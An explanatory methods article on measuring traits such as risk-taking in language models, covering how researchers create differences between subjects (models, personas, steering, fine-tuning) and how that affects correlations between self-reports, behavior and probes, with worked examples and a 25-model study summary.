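# Creating trait variance for cross-method correlations in language model studies

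## Why a validity correlation needs subjects that differ

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. For several years, researchers have given such models psychological questionnaires and scored the answers for traits such as extraversion or willingness to take risks. Questionnaires are appealing because a few dozen rating questions take minutes, while a proper test of how a model acts over many tasks and conversations takes far longer. But they can replace that test only if the ratings are informative about how the model acts. Researchers check this with a standard method from psychology, scoring the same set of subjects both ways and computing the correlation between the two sets of scores.

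A correlation can't be computed from a single model. Suppose a model rates its own willingness to take risks at 4 out of 7 and then turns over 12 of 32 cards in a gambling game. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the methods agree, because we don't know whether 12 cards is high or low until other players have taken a turn. If a second model rated itself 6 and turned over 20 cards, that would be slight evidence that the methods agree. If it turned over only 5, that would be slight evidence that they don't. Psychologists rarely have to think about this because people already differ before a study begins, but researchers who study language models have to find or create those differences.

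### One trait, three methods

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari et al., 2023) describes personality as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behavior. A trait is one dimension of such a pattern, on which an individual can be higher or lower. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) points out that psychologists define human personality through differences between people. Sühr and colleagues also warn against assuming that a human test measures the same trait in a model, so "trait" here means only a tendency that might show up in several kinds of measurement, with no claim about an inner life.

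Risk-taking, the readiness to accept a chance of loss for the sake of a larger gain, is a good example because researchers have measured it in models in very different ways, though it is also a difficult one. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers measures of risk preference in people, describes a continuing debate over whether risk preference is a stable and coherent trait.

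A self-report is a model's description of itself, usually given as ratings on questionnaire items. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used the DOSPERT scale, on which respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky activities, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). They presented each item separately and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each rating. An item's score is the logarithm of the probability of a 5, 6 or 7 minus the logarithm of the probability of a 1, 2 or 3. They also gave the models a general personality questionnaire that doesn't mention risk, and combined its five trait scores into a profile that earlier research had found in human risk-takers: high extraversion and openness, and low neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

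A behavioral measure is a score taken from what a model does in a task or an open conversation. In the Columbia Card Task, which Kocielnik and colleagues adapted for models, the player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, and a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model states beforehand how many cards it would turn, and the score compares the probability that it names more than 16 with the probability that it names 16 or fewer. A second game works the same way, except that the model chooses how many times to pump a balloon that bursts at an unknown point. Stating a number in a text game is a limited form of behavior, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out longer sequences of action. Open conversation gives richer material but requires raters. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior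 Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 replies to everyday user prompts and had people and other language models rate them.

A probe scores a trait from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. The probe is a direction in the space of those numbers, defined by a weight for each activation. The researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products to get the score. In one of their methods for finding the weights, Kocielnik and colleagues ranked 60 card-game boards by how many cards the model could be expected to turn, split them into a high and a low group, and trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart from the activations. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, which regresses the model's preferences among gambles on its activations.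 Both studies used these directions to steer the model's behavior, but a researcher can also use them to score the trait.

### Why agreement between unlike methods counts

A cross-method correlation is the correlation, across subjects, between scores from two different methods of measuring the same trait. Psychologists treat a high correlation as evidence that the methods are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A questionnaire and a card game, for example, have different weaknesses, so if the subjects who score high on one also score high on the other, the trait is a more likely explanation than a flaw common to both methods.

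In their classic paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by "maximally different methods". They argued that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both cause its scores to vary. Some people, for example, tick high numbers on any form. A researcher therefore has to judge a correlation against others, in a table where several methods each measure several traits. In the invented table that opens their article, two methods of measuring one trait correlate at 0.57. Two different traits correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method but only 0.22 when measured by different methods, and the shared method accounts for the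 difference. Agreement on the same trait is called convergent validity, while discriminant validity requires that measures of different traits not correlate too highly.

Language model studies apply this logic too, though often at the reliability end of the continuum. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) wrote three forms of one questionnaire that shared no sentences and correlated the scores across forms. This removes the influence of particular wordings, but all three forms are still self-reports. Serapio-García and colleagues tested convergent validity with two personality questionnaires of different length and origin, which are also both self-reports. A probe can also depend on the method it is compared with. If a researcher fits a probe to a model's choices in the card game, the probe and the game are not independent methods,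 so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the game and a probe built from something else.

### Pearson's correlation, worked through

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. For n subjects with scores x on one method and y on the other, and with x̄ and ȳ as the averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

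The numerator multiplies each subject's distance from the average on one method by its distance from the average on the other, then adds up the products. A product is positive when the subject is on the same side of both averages and negative when it is on opposite sides. The denominator rescales the total so that r runs from −1 to 1. With only one subject, every distance is zero, so r is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

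Take five subjects with invented scores. Their average self-report is 3.4 and their average behavior score is 3.

| Subject | Self-report | Behavior | Distance from 3.4 | Distance from 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1.4 | −2 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | −1 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.2 |

The products add up to 6. The squared distances add up to 5.2 for self-report and 10 for behavior, so r = 6 / √(5.2 × 10) = 0.83. Most psychologists would call that excellent agreement, though five subjects are far too few to trust it.

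If we leave out A and E, the remaining self-reports are 3, 3 and 4, and the remaining behavior scores are 2, 4 and 3. The self-reports differ from their new average by −⅓, −⅓ and ⅔, and the behavior scores differ from theirs by −1, 1 and 0. The products are ⅓, −⅓ and 0, which sum to 0, so r is exactly 0. The questionnaire, the game and the scores of B, C and D have not changed. A and E accounted for nearly all of the agreement because only they were far from the average on both methods.

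A little algebra explains why. Sühr and colleagues set out the standard model, in which the answer to a test item is a constant, plus the hidden trait multiplied by a number called a loading, plus noise. The same equation can describe a whole method. Write the self-report as X = a + λξ + ε and the behavior score as Y = b + μξ + δ, where ξ is the trait, λ and μ are the loadings, and ε and δ are noise. If the noise in each method is unrelated to the trait and to the noise in the other, then

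$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \lambda\mu\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$$

The covariance on the left is the numerator of Pearson's formula divided by the number of subjects. Var(ξ) is the trait variance, which measures how much the subjects differ on the trait. If they do not differ at all, the covariance is zero however good the two methods are. Even a questionnaire and a game that measured the trait perfectly apart from a little noise would then show no correlation.

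Two practical conditions follow from the formula. All subjects must be scored on the same scale within each method, though the two methods can use different units, such as ratings and numbers of cards. The scores must also come in pairs, so the same subject has to fill in the questionnaire and play the game, which is trivial to arrange when the subjects are people.

### What counts as a subject

Nothing about a language model settles where one subject ends and the next begins. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) discusses this difficulty for tests that researchers carry over from brains to machines. A human participant is one draw from a population and also varies from trial to trial. A checkpoint, which is a model with its weights (the numbers it learned in training) frozen, is one system that computes the same thing whenever it receives the same input.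 It isn't drawn from a population, and any variation has to come from what the experimenter puts in. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to treat a model as one participant or many, and defend that choice.

A "subject" here is whatever contributes one data point to a correlation, such as a model, a model with a persona, a model at one steering dose, or a fine-tuned variant. Averaging repeated answers from an unchanged subject makes its data point more precise but does not add subjects. Contreras gave each model every item 30 times and averaged the answers, so each model still contributed one data point.

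When each point is a different model, the between-model correlation shows whether models that describe themselves as risk-takers also tend to take more risks. A within-model correlation compares different conditions of a single model and measures whether its risk-taking also rises when something raises its self-described risk-taking. Researchers have five main sources of variation, and each can distort the correlation in a different way.

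**Different models.** The researcher uses models as they come from their developers and applies both measurements to each one. Contreras used 25 models from 17 developers. Plisiecki and colleagues used 206 models, including 67 pairs that each consist of a base checkpoint, which has had only its first training on text, and the assistant its developer made by training it further. They counted each pair as two models. Probes are poorly suited to this design because activations have arbitrary units that differ between models.

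In a **parameter grid**, one model runs repeatedly, with no persona, under different settings of temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word), random seed (the starting value for that randomness) and system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeated runs. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) crossed three temperatures, three seeds and three system prompts, and kept each combination the same across the questionnaire and the task so that the scores could be paired.

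In persona prompting, the researcher prompts a model to answer or act as a described character, and each character becomes a subject. Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short self-descriptions from a collection of dialogues, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", and varied the wording of the instructions around them to get 1,250 combinations. They used each combination on every test, so a score on one test could be paired with a score on another.

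In **activation steering**, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs, instead of changing the prompt. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues added the same direction while a model filled in the questionnaire and while it played the card game, and varied the direction's sign and strength. Each combination of sign and strength can then serve as a subject, with the text of the questionnaire and the game unchanged.

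A **fine-tuned variant** is a copy of a model whose weights have been changed by further training. A researcher might train one copy on examples of risky choices, another on cautious ones and several more on mixtures, then give them all the questionnaire and the game without adding a persona to the prompt or altering the activations directly. The copies share an origin, like conditions of one model, but each has its own weights, like separate models.

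## How the source of the differences changes the correlation

In the equation X = a + λξ + ε, subjects' scores differ only because of the trait and noise. The equation leaves out the influence of the method, which Campbell and Fiske stressed. Studies of language models often add another source of differences, because the researcher deliberately varies the subjects with a persona or steering direction, which can change the scores without changing the trait.

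### What goes into a score

An equation with room for all of this is

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{trait} + b \times \text{general response tendency} + d \times \text{manipulation} + \text{error}$$

The equation no longer includes the constant, because it is the same for every subject and doesn't affect a correlation, and a is now the loading on the trait. The general response tendency is a subject's habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as choosing high numbers. The manipulation is whatever the researcher does to make the subjects differ, and its value is larger for subjects that receive more of it. The coefficient d covers only the manipulation's direct effect, which is the change in a score that doesn't come from a change in the trait. If a persona makes a model more willing to accept losses and the model turns over more cards as a result, that change belongs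 to the trait term. The change belongs to d if the model only picks ratings to match a word in the persona, such as "daring".

Each method has its own a, b and d. With T for the trait, G for the general response tendency, M for the manipulation, and subscripts 1 for self-report and 2 for behavior,

$$X_1 = a_1T + b_1G + d_1M + e_1, \qquad X_2 = a_2T + b_2G + d_2M + e_2$$

To find the covariance, measure every quantity from its average, multiply the two equations together and average the result over subjects. If T, G, M and the two errors are all uncorrelated with one another, products of unlike things, such as T times G, average to zero. Only the products of like with like survive:

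$$r = \frac{a_1a_2\mathrm{Var}(T) + b_1b_2\mathrm{Var}(G) + d_1d_2\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2)}}$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_j) = a_j^2\mathrm{Var}(T) + b_j^2\mathrm{Var}(G) + d_j^2\mathrm{Var}(M) + \mathrm{Var}(e_j)$$

Only a₁a₂Var(T) is evidence that both methods measure the trait. The term with b₁b₂ is common-method variance, agreement that arises when both methods pick up the same response habit. The term with d₁d₂ is agreement that the researcher introduced. The correlation combines all three, so its size isn't enough to determine how much came from each.

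In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's results. In the equation, this means that T exists and a isn't zero. The definition doesn't mention correlation, so two good methods stay valid even among subjects that don't differ and whose scores therefore don't correlate. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues take up this causal view and contrast it with current guidelines, which tie validity to whether an interpretation of the scores is acceptable, even when the interpretation isn't about measurement. The causal view is more useful here because it gives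 a researcher a definite list of things to rule out.

Common-method variance is largest when the two methods look alike, as two questionnaires do. Questionnaire designers reduce b by wording half the items in the opposite direction, so that a habit of choosing high numbers raises the score on some items and lowers it on others. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' ratings of four concepts, including wellbeing and impulsivity, with probes for the same concepts. In four of the six pairs of concepts, the correlation between the probes didn't explain the correlation between the ratings. A shared response habit would produce this pattern. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports that, in eight models, correlations within one method exceeded correlations across methods by 0.52 on average. Each of those correlations was calculated over the traits and values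 of a single model rather than over subjects.

The table shows what the equation implies in some simple cases. The error variance is 1 for both methods, and every coefficient is 1 or 0.

| What makes the subjects differ | Covariance | Variance of self-report | Variance of behavior | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait, variance 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Trait, variance 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
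| Manipulation acting directly on both methods, variance 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Trait, variance 0.25, and manipulation acting on self-report only, variance 4 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Two equal groups, 2 standard deviations apart on both measures | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

### When the subjects differ too little, or too much

When only the trait varies, r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + 1). Raising Var(T) from 0.25 to 4 therefore raises r from 0.20 to 0.80, even though the questionnaire, the game and the noise stay the same. A researcher would probably discard the questionnaire after seeing only the lower figure and recommend it after seeing only the higher one. When a correlation is lower because the subjects differ too little on the trait, the effect is called range restriction.

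The effect is familiar in medicine. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist measurement and body mass index correlated at 0.85. The study also reported different correlations for different categories of body mass index. Dividing patients by body mass index removes much of the variation that produced the 0.85, so different correlations within the categories don't necessarily mean that the two measures are related differently there.

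*Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) calculates how the reliability of the same 15-item scale, meaning the share of variance in its scores that isn't error, depends on who takes it. Reliability is 0.81 for the whole population, 0.42 for the middle half of the trait distribution, and 0.35 for the top or bottom quarter alone. Pooling the top and bottom quarters and leaving out everybody in between raises it to 0.88.

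Psychologists call that last arrangement an extreme-groups design. Alfred Binet used it in 1900, when he gave mental tests to the 5 children he considered most intelligent in a class of 32 and the 6 he considered least intelligent. The design makes a linear relation easier to detect with a given number of subjects. When comparing two group averages, it is best to take about 27% of the population from each end. But the design also inflates r. If two measures correlate at 0.50 across a normally distributed population, keeping only the top and bottom quarters on one of them raises the correlation to about 0.62. The design also hides any bend in the relation among the missing middle cases. Preacher (2015) notes in *Extreme Groups Designs* that the slope of the regression line stays unbiased, and suggests that the design may be most useful in pilot studies.

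A study that gives a model one reckless persona and one timid persona resembles an extreme-groups design, except that the researcher creates the extremes instead of finding them. Preacher and colleagues extend their warning to such experiments. If an experimenter compares no distraction with heavy distraction, the standardized effect size may apply only to those two levels.

Parameter grids may have the opposite problem, varying the trait too little. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, decomposed the variance of a safety rating averaged across several language-model judges. The panel of judges accounted for 43.8% of it, prompt wording for less than 0.5%, and temperature for a negligible share. These figures come from ratings of other models' answers and don't carry over to risk-taking, but they are a reason to check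 how much a trait varies over a grid before interpreting a low correlation.

Karl Pearson published a correction for restricted range in 1903. Let u be the standard deviation of one measure in the full population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. Then

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The same formula lowers a correlation that an extreme-groups design has inflated. But it assumes that the researcher chose subjects by their scores on one measure, which leaves the slope unchanged, and it fails when the trait variance has changed. Between the first and second rows of the table, the standard deviation of self-report doubles (u = 2). The formula raises the correlation from 0.20 to only 0.38, when the actual value is 0.80, because the slope of behavior on self-report also changes. It is 0.2 when the trait variance is 0.25 and most of the spread in self-report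 is error, and 0.8 when the trait variance is 4. A researcher with a low correlation from a narrow set of subjects therefore can't use the formula to scale it up without knowing how much of the spread is error, and would usually do better to find subjects that differ more.

### When the manipulation reaches the scores directly

In the third row of the table, the trait doesn't vary. A manipulation with variance 4 acts directly on both methods, perhaps because the prompt tells the model to prefer large numbers, and the model then gives high ratings on the questionnaire and names a high number of cards in the game. The correlation is 0.80, as in the second row, where the trait produces all of the covariance. The covariance and both variances are also the same in the two rows. So no analysis of the two columns of scores can show whether the methods measure the trait well or not at all. The researcher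 needs other information, such as scores from a third method that the manipulation is unlikely to affect directly.

Direct effects can also hide a real relation. In the fourth row, the trait has a variance of 0.25, which by itself gives r = 0.20. A manipulation then adds a variance of 4 to the self-reports without changing the behavior. The covariance stays at 0.25, but the variance of self-report rises from 1.25 to 5.25, so r falls to 0.25 / √(5.25 × 1.25), or about 0.10, even though the questionnaire is as sensitive to the trait as before. Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, observed that variation in treatment is only error to a psychologist who studies correlations.

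If the direct effects have opposite signs, the correlation can turn negative. For example, a prompt might ask the model to sound adventurous but protect the user's points. Suppose the trait variance is still 0.25, and the manipulation raises self-report with d₁ = 1 and lowers risk-taking in the game with d₂ = −0.5. The covariance is 0.25 − 2 = −1.75, and r is about −0.51, although a is 1 for both methods.

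Most manipulations probably do some of each, changing the trait and also reaching the scores directly. Write the trait as T = T₀ + kM, where T₀ is the level the subject would have had anyway and k is how strongly the manipulation changes it. The manipulation then contributes this much to the covariance:

$$(a_1k + d_1)(a_2k + d_2)\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

In the expanded product, only the term a₁a₂k²Var(M) comes from the trait acting on both methods. If both a's are 1, k and both d's are 0.5, and Var(M) is 4, the total is 4 and this term contributes 1. The two direct effects together contribute another 1, and the remaining 2 comes from the trait acting on one method while the manipulation acts directly on the other. A manipulation check would confirm that the trait changed, even though three quarters of the agreement depends on the manipulation's direct effects.

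The order of the measurements can produce a correlation in a similar way. If the questionnaire stays in the conversation while the model plays the game, the model's own ratings are part of the text it responds to. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik and colleagues call the resulting agreement context priming and contrast it with common-cause coupling, in which a stable state of the model shapes both the ratings and the behavior.

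### When the subjects fall into groups

Like manipulation, a difference between groups can produce a correlation without a shared trait. In the last row of the table, half of the subjects average −1 on both measures and half average +1. Within each group, both measures have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. The difference between the groups adds 1 to the covariance and to each variance, and the spread within the groups adds another 1 to each variance, so r = 1 / 2. For two groups of equal size whose means are D within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, r = D² / (D² + 4).

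In *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, Saccenti simulated two groups of 100 observations with averages 3 standard deviations apart. The correlations within the groups were 0.01 and 0.08, but the correlation over all 200 observations was 0.76. This is higher than the 0.69 the formula gives for D = 3 because the simulated groups happened to lie slightly farther apart, with slightly less spread within them. In another example, the two measures correlated at 0.72 within each group but only 0.20 in the pooled data. One extreme observation can act as a group of its own and pull a correlation of zero close to 1. Ranking the scores before correlating them protects against one or two such observations but not against many.

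Language models often fall into groups. Developers release families of related models, and a set of subjects may mix base checkpoints with the assistants trained from them, as Plisiecki and colleagues' set did. If assistants on average describe themselves as more cautious than base checkpoints do, and also take fewer cards, the two measures will correlate over the whole set whether or not they agree among the assistants. The correlation is real, and someone who knew only a model's questionnaire score could use it to better predict the model's behavior. But they could predict it just as well if they knew only whether the model was an assistant. Subtracting each group's average from its members' scores before computing r removes the difference between groups, and would reduce the 0.50 in the table to zero.

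### Between models and within one model

Repeated measurements of several models have the same structure, with each model as a group and each condition as a member. Suppose three models answer a questionnaire and play the card game under three prompts. In this invented example, each cell gives the self-report first and then the number of cards.

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt | Average |
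|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 18 | 3, 20 | 4, 22 | 3, 20 |
| Q | 3, 12 | 4, 14 | 5, 16 | 4, 14 |
| S | 4, 6 | 5, 8 | 6, 10 | 5, 8 |

Within every model, each extra point of self-report goes with two extra cards, so the within-model correlation is +1. Across the models' averages, each extra point goes with six fewer cards, so the correlation is −1. Over all nine cells, the correlation is −0.45. The sum of products in Pearson's formula is −24, with +12 from differences within models and −36 from differences between them. Researchers could honestly report any of these figures if they explained which one it was.

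Such a pattern is plausible. The developer of S might have trained it to describe itself as adventurous and, separately, to avoid losses in tasks, while P was trained the opposite way. A bold prompt would still raise both scores in both models. Borsboom (2009) gives a human example in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Coffee might make every individual more neurotic even though people who drink a lot of it are, on average, less neurotic than people who drink little. Both can be true because the first is an effect within each person and the second is a difference between people. Borsboom argues that the two kinds of result can support the same hypothesis only if the differences between people come entirely from the process at work inside each of them. That seems unlikely to hold generally for language models, because they differ in their training data, their size and what their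 developers rewarded, and a prompt changes none of these.

The score equation also shows why the two correlations have different weaknesses. G can vary a good deal between models because each developer trains its own answering style into a model. Within one model, G is probably steadier and largely drops out of the covariance. But a single model has few natural differences, so M has to supply the variation, and M also introduces direct effects.

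### Three questions for one coefficient

To find the least reckless model for a job that involves financial risk, a company needs a measure that ranks the available models correctly. The relevant evidence is a between-model correlation over similar models. Correlations over personas or steering doses don't bear on this directly, because the company is choosing among models. The ranking may also change from one setting to another. Cronbach cites an experiment by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna, in which children either watched a film about a boy and his toy elephant or read the words of its soundtrack. A mental test correlated at 0.77 with what the children learned from the film and at 0.30 with what they learned from the text, although the two groups learned about equally well on average. Similarly, a questionnaire could predict how models rank in a card game but not in a long negotiation.

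Once the company has installed a model, it may want to ask the model a few questions at intervals to check whether the instructions and documents in the current conversation have made it more reckless than usual. For this, the measure has to track changes in one model across contexts. The right evidence is a within-model correlation over realistic contexts. The between-model correlation could be −1, as in the invented example, and the measure would still suit this purpose.

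The developer of the model might ask instead whether the measure responds when the trait is changed, for example by training meant to make the model more careful. Answering this takes an experiment, and of the three questions it is the closest to the causal definition of validity. The developer needs a way to confirm that the trait changed without relying on the measure being tested. The slope is more informative than r because it describes how far the score moves for a given change in the trait, while r also depends on the range of changes the developer tried. A measure can pass this test and still rank models badly if differences in answering style between models are large compared with differences in the trait. It can also fail the test but rank models well if developers' training has produced cautious talk and cautious action in the same models, without either causing the other.

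### Created variance and found variance

Psychologists divided over a version of this choice long ago, and Cronbach described the result as two separate disciplines. Experimental psychologists were interested only in variation they had created, and treated differences between individuals as error. Correlational psychologists studied variation that already existed "between individuals, social groups, and species", and treated differences in conditions as error. He thought each was discarding what the other needed. A psychologist validating a test of anxiety, for instance, has a theory that predicts which groups will be more anxious and which situations will make people anxious. Correlations between existing groups can test the first prediction, but only an experiment can test the second. In another of his examples, one researcher measures how personally involved people are in a task and another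 raises their involvement experimentally. If the results agree, that is some reason to believe that both are studying the same variable.

Language models make it easy to create trait differences experimentally. In an afternoon, a researcher can give one model hundreds of personas or steer it at twenty doses, knowing that only the persona or dose differs between conditions. Existing models that differ in a trait may also differ in size, age, developer and much else. Creating variance also overcomes range restriction. If current assistants all avoid risk to about the same degree, comparing them will give a low correlation even with good instruments, so a researcher who wants to know whether a questionnaire can detect recklessness has to produce some reckless subjects. Because the conditions can run from very cautious to very bold in small steps, the researcher can also check whether the two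 scores rise together across the whole range or only at the ends.

However, the researcher knows only that the persona raised both scores, not whether it did so through the trait, and the third row of the table shows how little the correlation helps to settle this. The size of the correlation also depends largely on the range of doses the researcher chooses. With the two instruments in the table, a trait variance of 1 gives r = 0.50 and a trait variance of 9 gives r = 0.90, so a wide enough range of effective doses will make almost any pair of measures with some sensitivity to the trait look excellent. No natural population of doses exists to settle which range is right. Messing similarly treats temperature as a dose and not as something that researchers sample. A high correlation over chosen doses can therefore show that agreement is possible, but it isn't an estimate of how well the methods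 agree among models that people use.

Comparing scores only among subjects that received the same dose of the manipulation controls for direct effects, but it also removes the trait variance that the manipulation created. If the remaining trait variance is 0.25, the correlation falls back to r = 0.20. Measuring a second trait that the manipulation shouldn't affect may be more productive. If a risk persona also raises ratings of musical taste, something other than risk-taking has changed in how the model answers. Researchers can also create the same trait difference by two unrelated means, such as a persona and a steering direction, because the persona's wording and the steering direction's side effects are unlikely to distort both measures in the same way. Agreement under both would be harder to attribute to direct effects, though a model that has learned what a bold subject is supposed to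 say and do might produce that agreement in either case.

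## Studies that compare different models

Studies of people measure subjects as they are. The closest equivalent for language models is to measure each model, as its developer released it, by two methods. No persona or steering direction can then directly affect the scores, and the result is relevant to a company choosing a model. But the researcher cannot control how much the models differ on the trait or what else differs between them.

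### Self-report and behavior in 25 models

Several studies had found that personality questionnaires predict models' behavior poorly, but they had used questionnaires written for people. The poor predictions could be because models describe themselves badly or because human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. Contreras tried to separate these explanations by writing 300 items about things language models do. Of these, 240 are statements that a model rates from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

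The 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, which came to about 225,000 answers. Contreras then used factor analysis, a technique that groups items whose scores rise and fall together across subjects, and kept 100 of the statements in five groups:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
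- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers that nobody asked for

The models' scores on these scales were very repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between the first 15 runs and the last 15.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each trait, and collected five replies to each prompt from every model, for a total of 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of a subset of 300 replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also served as judges, and each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, and its last column gives the reliability of the models' average human ratings.

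| Trait | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human and LLM ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.51, so both kinds of rater can detect differences between models in the replies, but the self-reports mostly don't reflect those differences.

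Noise in the human ratings accounts for some of the shortfall. Given the reliabilities in the table, even a perfect questionnaire would be expected to correlate with the ratings at only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Contreras divided each observed correlation by the expected maximum for that trait to estimate the correlation without this noise. The estimate was 0.71 for verbosity but between −0.18 and 0.26 for the other four traits.

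Guardedness is the clearest failure because the human ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

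Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 has an interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Analyzing the prompts one at a time gave firmer evidence, with a positive correlation on 13 of the 20 prompts and an average of 0.22. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) but was somewhat better at predicting how often it offered to do more (0.35), so the self-reports may be related to unrequested extras rather than to length.

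The scenario items covered the same candidate traits as the statements, and the same models answered both, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (mean correlation −0.07). A model's position on a rating scale may therefore depend partly on how it responds to rating scales, which is a problem even before the ratings are compared with behavior. Contreras accepts that the gap between self-report and behavior could partly reflect the difference between survey prompts and open conversation.

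### When the second method is another language model

On responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, although both rated replies from the same models and agreed with each other at 0.59. Part of the difference may be due to the judges' greater precision, since they rated many more replies, but correcting for noise in the human ratings raises 0.18 to only 0.26. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the difference either, since the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them.

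Contreras suggests that developers' training gives models a shared standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model close to that standard would endorse statements about adapting to users and engaging with them. It would also write replies that other models rate as responsive, whether or not people do. In the score equation, closeness to the standard is a general tendency G that affects self-report and judge ratings more than human ratings. The three judges were also among the 25 models in the study.

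The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, which wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing five traits. Contreras also checked whether a single trait could account for all three correlations. Suppose it affects standardized self-reports, judge ratings and human ratings with loadings a, b and c, all between 0 and 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings is then ac, and the other two correlations are ab and bc. Their product, ab²c, can't be larger than ac, so self-reports and human ratings should correlate at roughly 0.3 or more. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

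Even so, a researcher who had used only LLM judges would have reported a correlation of 0.53 and probably concluded that the responsiveness scale was valid. More judges wouldn't have exposed the problem if they all shared the same standard. The judges also had their own bias on verbosity, where their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A second method is more informative when its errors have different causes from the first method's. LLM judges are cheap enough to score every reply, but a study that relies on them should also have people rate some replies and report whether the self-reports agree with both sets of ratings.

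### Other comparisons of self-report and behavior

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched self-report to behavior more closely. They rewrote statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about the advice a model gives. From each statement, they generated 16 situations in which a user has to choose between two actions, one of which expresses the trait. After human checks, 2,262 situations remained. The behavioral score is the share of a model's answers that recommend the action expressing the trait. For the comparison with self-report, they used only situations on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, to exclude those with an obviously right answer.

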